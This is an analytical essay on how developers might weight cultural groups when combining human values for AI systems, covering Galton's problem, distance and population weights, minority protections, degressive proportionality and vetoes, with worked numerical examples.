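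Seth Baum distinguishes two reasons for consulting many people. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The "wise crowd" reason is that many people tend to reach better answers together. This second reason requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Arguments about weighting by distance often rely on only one of these reasons and have little force for someone who accepts only the other.

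### Similar cultures as copies of one witness

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have taken their customs from a common source. In that case, as *Parasites and politics* reports the objection, the customs would be duplicate copies of one original. Researchers now call this Galton's problem. As an argument about weights, it runs:

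1. Many similar cultures inherited their values from a common source.
2. A witness who repeats another witness's story adds no evidence.
3. Counting every similar culture in full therefore counts one source many times.
4. So a developer should reduce the weights of similar cultures.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, used the relatedness of languages to estimate shared cultural ancestry, which accounted for roughly 50 percent of the variation between nations on the traditional to secular-rational axis of the cultural map and 80 percent on the survival to self-expression axis. Muthukrishna and colleagues found no reliable link between language and distance from the United States, but Claessens and colleagues compared all nations with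 one another and counted all the languages spoken in each. Researchers often treat Italy and Spain as separate cases, although *From Text to Thought* puts the overlap between Italian and Spanish vocabulary at 80 percent.

A standard formula shows how much dependence matters. If *n* witnesses are equally reliable and their errors correlate at *ρ*, together they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

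independent witnesses. Ten related countries with *ρ* = 0.5 are worth only 1.8. If an eleventh, unrelated country disagrees with them, equal country weights give the ten 91 percent of the total. The weights that make the average most accurate give them 65 percent, and if the ten are perfect copies, 50 percent.

However, *ρ* is the correlation between the witnesses' errors, and a cultural distance measures only how similar their answers are. If two witnesses who have never met tell the same story, their agreement is excellent evidence, but a redundancy discount based on distance would penalise them as much as two who had copied each other. Sweden is closer to Japan than to the United States on the cultural map, yet it shares far more history with the United States. Galton's problem is therefore a reason to discount societies for common descent rather than for similarity.

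The argument also depends on the wise-crowd reason for giving people a say. If people should have a say because a decision affects them, it doesn't matter where they got their opinions, and two citizens who read the same newspaper still get two votes. Voting theorists worry mostly about duplicate options, not like-minded voters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses instant-runoff voting to combine simulated jurors' rankings of a language model's possible answers. Adding a near-copy of one answer doesn't change the outcome, and like-minded jurors keep their full votes.

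Discounting duplicate voters seems fairer for software than for people. Baum points out that if AI systems had standing, someone could copy one until the copies outvoted everyone else. Making a thousand identical copies share one vote would prevent this. People in Tonga and Tuvalu, by contrast, inherited customs from the same Polynesian ancestors, but they have lived separate lives and could have rejected those customs.

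### Moral insight that few people share

The next argument is about what a consensus value system might lose:

1. A small, distinct culture may understand something about morality that other cultures have missed or forgotten.
2. Under population weights, its view would have almost no influence.
3. Losing such an insight would be serious if one standard covered the whole world.
4. So distinct cultures should get extra weight.

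Population weights are not as neutral as they look, because population sizes partly reflect past killing. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives the example of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations for their own sake than other populations do. They would make up a much larger share of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them, although imported diseases make it hard to say how much larger. Baum argues that building an AI system without accounting for this history in effect accepts that "might makes right".

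But extra weight is a poor way to preserve an insight. A people of 100,000 makes up about 0.001 percent of the world's population, and multiplying its weight by ten raises that to only 0.01 percent. Its insight is more likely to matter if those writing the standard hear the reasons for it and are convinced, in which case the weight is irrelevant. Distance is also a poor guide to historical injustice. If a government forces a people to adopt the majority's language and beliefs, their measured distance from the majority shrinks, so they would receive less weight because they were assimilated.

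### Being unusual is no evidence of being right

Critics can turn the wise-crowd reason against distance weighting:

1. Distance measures how much a culture disagrees with others, not which of them is right.
2. If cultures judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a lone dissenter is probably wrong.
3. So giving the dissenter extra weight makes the consensus less reliable.

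Suppose ten cultures each have a 60 percent chance of being right on a yes/no question, and nine say yes. If their judgments are independent, the odds in favour of yes are 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 26 to 1. A defender could reply that the nine may be copies of one source, in which case there is only one independent judgment on each side and the odds are even. Dependence can therefore cancel the evidence against a dissenter, but it can't make the dissenter more likely to be right than the rest.

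The defender could also question whether most cultures are usually right. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month. Sweden was an outlier in 1979, when it became the first country to ban parents from hitting their children. But anyone who thinks Sweden was right thinks so because of what hitting does to children, and Sweden's distance from other countries doesn't strengthen that case.

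### Permanent minorities

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who regularly vote on white supremacy. All the white voters always vote for it and all the black voters against, so it always passes. Everyone has an equal vote, yet the black voters plainly have a complaint. The argument for distance weights generalises from such cases:

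1. A group that loses every vote is at the majority's mercy, even if all votes count equally.
2. Political equality requires some protection against this.
3. Culturally distant groups are likely to lose repeatedly.
4. So they should get extra weight.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh (2021) defends the second premise. Members of a permanent majority benefit from the "power of numbers", since they can expect others to support whatever they support. Formally unequal institutions such as federalism can therefore sometimes make people more equal.

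Ingham and Kolodny doubt that individual members of the majority have more power than members of the minority. If one white voter had switched and everyone else had voted the same way, white supremacy would still have passed, just as it would have if one black voter had switched. Abizadeh's account seems to depend on the assumption that the other white voters would have switched too. By that reasoning, a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it has power over the weather. Ingham and Kolodny don't deny that black voters have a complaint, which could be about the oppressive policy itself or about their lack of power as a group.

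Whichever account is right, extra weight does little to help. Doubling the weight of every black vote gives the minority 2,000,000 votes against 2,000,001, so it still loses every time, though with slightly more weight it would always win. When two fixed blocs vote on yes/no questions, changing the weights can change only which bloc dominates. Averaging their positions would divide influence more smoothly, but it would be unacceptable to compromise with white supremacy by adopting half of it.

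Distance also does not identify the groups that need protection. Jackson and Medvedev found that rich countries tend to lie further from the global median, but few people would consider a rich country such as Norway vulnerable. A people can also be in serious danger from neighbours who share nearly all its values.

### Equal claims of persons

A more basic objection is that distance weights treat cultures, not people, as the ones with claims:

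1. A worldwide standard affects individual people, who have equal claims to influence it.
2. Distance weights give people more or less influence according to how their compatriots' answers compare with other countries'.
3. That comparison has no bearing on anyone's claim.
4. So distance weights are unfair.

A defender might reply that equal concern for people doesn't always require weights in proportion to population. Barberà and Jackson (2003), in *On the Weights of Nations*, consider a union in which each country sends one representative to vote yes or no. They ask which weights would give people the greatest total benefit, counting everyone equally. If opinions in different countries are independent and no country leans towards one side, the best weight for country *i* is

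$$w_i = E\left[\text{supporters} - \text{opponents} \mid \text{the representative votes yes}\right]$$

when everyone cares equally about the result. In their example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Everyone is equally likely to favour either side, and representatives follow the majority at home. The three citizens of the large country all agree a quarter of the time, a surplus of 3, and otherwise divide two to one, a surplus of 1. The average is 1.5, so the weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third. If each person gains 1 point when their side wins and loses 1 when it doesn't, the expected total is 1.75. Under population weights the large country decides everything, and the total is 1.5.

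A country's best weight grows with its population, at a rate that depends on how its citizens' opinions are related. If all citizens form their opinions independently, the weight grows roughly with the square root of population, a rule Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. If every country has the same number of like-minded blocs, and larger countries have larger blocs, the weight grows in proportion to population.

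This reply justifies some unequal weights but not distance weights. The formula depends on agreement within a country and has no term for distance from other countries. It also assumes that countries' opinions are independent, but shared ancestry makes that doubtful. The adjustment is needed only because representatives do not convey how their citizens are divided, so a developer who has individual survey answers can count people directly instead.

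### Rewards for exaggeration

Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a way the person acting prefers. Distance weights make one kind of manipulation more profitable:

1. A group that reports more extreme views appears further from the others.
2. Distance weights then give it more influence.
3. A rule shouldn't pay groups to misstate their views.
4. So developers should reject distance weights.

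For example, four groups' true ratings of an act are 2, 4, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows what happens if the fourth group reports 10 instead of 7 and distances are measured on this question alone.

| Rule and fourth group's report | Its weight | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, reports 7 | 25% | 4.75 | anywhere from 4 to 6 |
| Equal weights, reports 10 | 25% | 5.5 | anywhere from 4 to 6 |
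| Distance weights, reports 7 | 26% | 4.6 | 4 |
| Distance weights, reports 10 | 35% | 5.9 | 6 |

A group already gains by exaggerating its view under an equally weighted average, and it gains more under distance weights. The difference is more striking for the median, because a group normally can't move it towards its own view by exaggerating, but can under distance weights.

Survey respondents would probably struggle to do this in practice, because they answer privately and don't coordinate. A developer could also use surveys that finished before anyone knew about the rule. Governments are a more realistic worry in future surveys. A country tends to look more distant when its people agree with each other, so a government could gain influence by silencing dissent.

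Population weights create worse incentives in extreme cases. Baum imagines a country building a very powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country then kills the first country's people so that the system will follow the rival's values. Baum thinks states might consider this only if the stakes were extraordinarily high, but no aggregation rule can fully prevent it.

Designers can manipulate the result too, by choosing whichever defensible method gives the answer they want. Distance weighting gives them many opportunities, since they choose the questions, the formula and often a similarity scale. They could reduce the temptation by publishing the method before they see any results.

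### Boundaries and the people inside them

Someone has to decide which people form a group before anyone can measure the distance between groups:

1. Different boundaries produce different distances and weights.
2. No set of boundaries is neutral.
3. So whoever draws the boundaries gains influence over the result without having to defend it morally.

Baum compares this to gerrymandering, drawing electoral districts to favour a party. Each US state has two senators regardless of population, so it matters politically which territories become states. Defenders of distance weighting can point out that equal country weights have this problem too, and that some rules prevent a country from gaining weight by splitting into identical parts. But real regions are not identical, so someone still has to decide which differences create a new group.

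Another objection concerns people who disagree with their compatriots. If a developer gives a country's average answer more weight, the extra influence goes mainly to the majority view. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity. A gay man in one of them gains nothing when his country's average counts for more, and he may have been afraid to give the interviewer his own view.

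A developer could answer this objection by giving weights to smaller groups, such as regions or religious minorities. But those groups also contain dissenters, so the same objection applies. If the developer keeps dividing until each group is one person, the rule gives the most weight to the person whose values differ most from everyone else's. A defender of weighting by distance therefore has to choose a larger unit and justify it. The best units are probably communities that people recognise as their own and that have institutions to speak for them, but a survey's list of countries leaves out many of these.

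### Aspirations instead of attitudes

Kazeev and Phan object to the whole project of combining existing values, whatever the weights. They argue that common attitudes often sustain failures that people themselves want to escape, and that AI should follow people's aspirations instead. In the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. In a European survey, 68 percent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. (The European figure is weaker evidence, because people can believe that bribery works and still condemn it.)

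Their alternative begins with a floor that no local preference can override. The AI system should aim for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor they distinguish three cases:

- Surface conventions, such as language, formality and date formats, should follow the user's culture.
- On legitimate tradeoffs, such as individualism against collectivism, the system should adapt its advice or present the range of reasonable views.
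- Values that violate the floor, such as acceptance of bribery, should have no influence on what the system recommends.

Weights would matter only for the legitimate tradeoffs, and even there a range of views may make a single consensus unnecessary.

One objection is that the floor is a product of Western thought since the Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be checked from outside it. Accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, whereas only people's opinions can settle what a population thinks of gender roles. Another objection is that the floor lacks democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that developers should publish the floor so people can challenge it. Others doubt that companies would adopt it, since users reward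 flattery. Kazeev and Phan answer that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect.

Kazeev and Phan also have to distinguish their proposal from coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. They say their floor can be checked now, while nobody knows how to work out humanity's idealised wishes. Baum doubts that more reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, reflected carefully and concluded that having children is wrong.

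The floor also seems too weak to stop an AI system from endorsing domestic violence and caste segregation, as Kazeev and Phan say it would. By lawfulness they mean that authorities apply rules predictably and to everyone, which puts little limit on what the rules allow. They note that parents may lawfully hit their children in over 130 jurisdictions. To exclude such practices reliably, they would need to add something like human rights, which lack the outside check they claim for the rest of the floor.

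The floor also doesn't settle the case of the young woman whose parents forbid her marriage. If the law lets her choose, the system can tell her so, but how much she should defer to her parents is a tradeoff between individual and family. Baum suggests a similar hybrid that uses an independent standard, such as total wellbeing, and gives people's combined values a role wherever that wouldn't greatly reduce wellbeing. Both designs reduce the number of questions that need weights, but some of the hardest remain.

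### Uses that ask less of the numbers

A developer can use distances to choose whom to consult without letting them determine how much anyone counts. Anthropologists built the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies, to avoid closely related cultures. A developer could similarly start with one country and keep adding the one furthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. Using the cultural fixation index (CFST) on the four countries from the earlier calculations, a developer who started with Sweden would add Colombia, then China and finally the United States. This addresses Galton's problem without reducing anyone's vote. It isn't a complete solution, since *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* reports that significant dependence remains even among the 186 societies. But an error in choosing whom to consult does much less harm than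 an error in a weight, because the worst result is usually a redundant interview.

Distances can also reveal gaps in coverage. If even the nearest consulted country to Egypt is culturally distant, the developer should probably recruit Egyptians. The number of countries alone can be misleading. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed requests for how AI should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries, but all of them were English-speaking online workers. A developer would also need to check who took part within each country.

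Developers can also use distance measures to flag issues on which no single standard would be acceptable. They should compare answers question by question, because an overall distance doesn't show which topics people disagree on. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people want AI to behave more like a human and others want the opposite, and that people also disagree about its safety restrictions. Even people who ask for the same thing can mean different things by it. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49 percent, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Many respondents also distinguished what AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which can sometimes resolve a conflict that averaging could not.

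A developer can test how far a result depends on the weights by calculating it under several sets. If equal country weights, population weights and distance weights all support the same rule, nobody needs to settle which weights are fairest. If they support different rules, the choice of weights needs a moral defence. Voting rules can be tested the same way. Freedman simulated jurors with moral outlooks from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries and found that both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could substantially change which answer won. One of the voting rules was the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in every ranking. Ordinary training on pooled human preferences implicitly works like the Borda count, which can give minorities too little influence.

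### Compromises that need no distance

Degressive proportionality gives small groups more than their share of the population but less than equality with large groups. The European Parliament uses it: Germany has 96 seats and Malta 6, although Germany has about 150 times as many people. A simple version makes a group's weight depend on its population *n* and a chosen exponent:

$$w_i \propto n_i^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

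Penrose's square-root rule uses an exponent of 0.5, halfway between equal country weights (0) and population weights (1). Applied to the same four countries, it gives China 56 percent of the weight, the United States 28, Colombia 11 and Sweden 5. One Swede counts about 12 times as much as one Chinese person under this rule, compared with 133 times under equal country weights.

The developer needs only population figures, which are much more reliable than cultural distances, and no group can increase its weight by exaggerating its views. But the exponent still needs a justification. Barberà and Jackson show that their two models of agreement within countries match two rival proposals for the Council of the European Union. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries less than proportional weight, while the draft constitution of 2003 proposed proportional weights. A country could also still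 gain weight by splitting, since two equal halves would together get 1.4 times the original weight under the square-root rule. And China, with 56 percent of the weight, would decide every yes/no vote among the four countries.

A minority veto can protect a group that would lose such votes by letting it block a decision but not impose one. This avoids the choice between a minority that always loses and one that always wins. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes protections for individual rights and for ethnic or religious minorities from those that serve actors who are already powerful, such as militaries and monarchies. It adds that some minority protections are essential to liberal democracy and others are opposed to it. A veto for a national government could easily be the latter kind, because the government might use it against the country's own minorities, whom individual rights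 protect better.

Vetoes also have to be rare. If 100 groups each had a veto and an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a proposed rule, fewer than 1 percent of proposals would pass. A developer could limit vetoes to matters that affect a group's way of life, but would then have to decide which matters those are.

An AI system also has no obvious status quo to fall back on after a veto, whereas the old law stays in force when a minority blocks a bill in parliament. If one group vetoes advice that supports the young woman's choice and another vetoes advice that supports her parents, the system still has to respond to her. Declining to advise her isn't neutral, because it leaves her alone with parents who have already said no.
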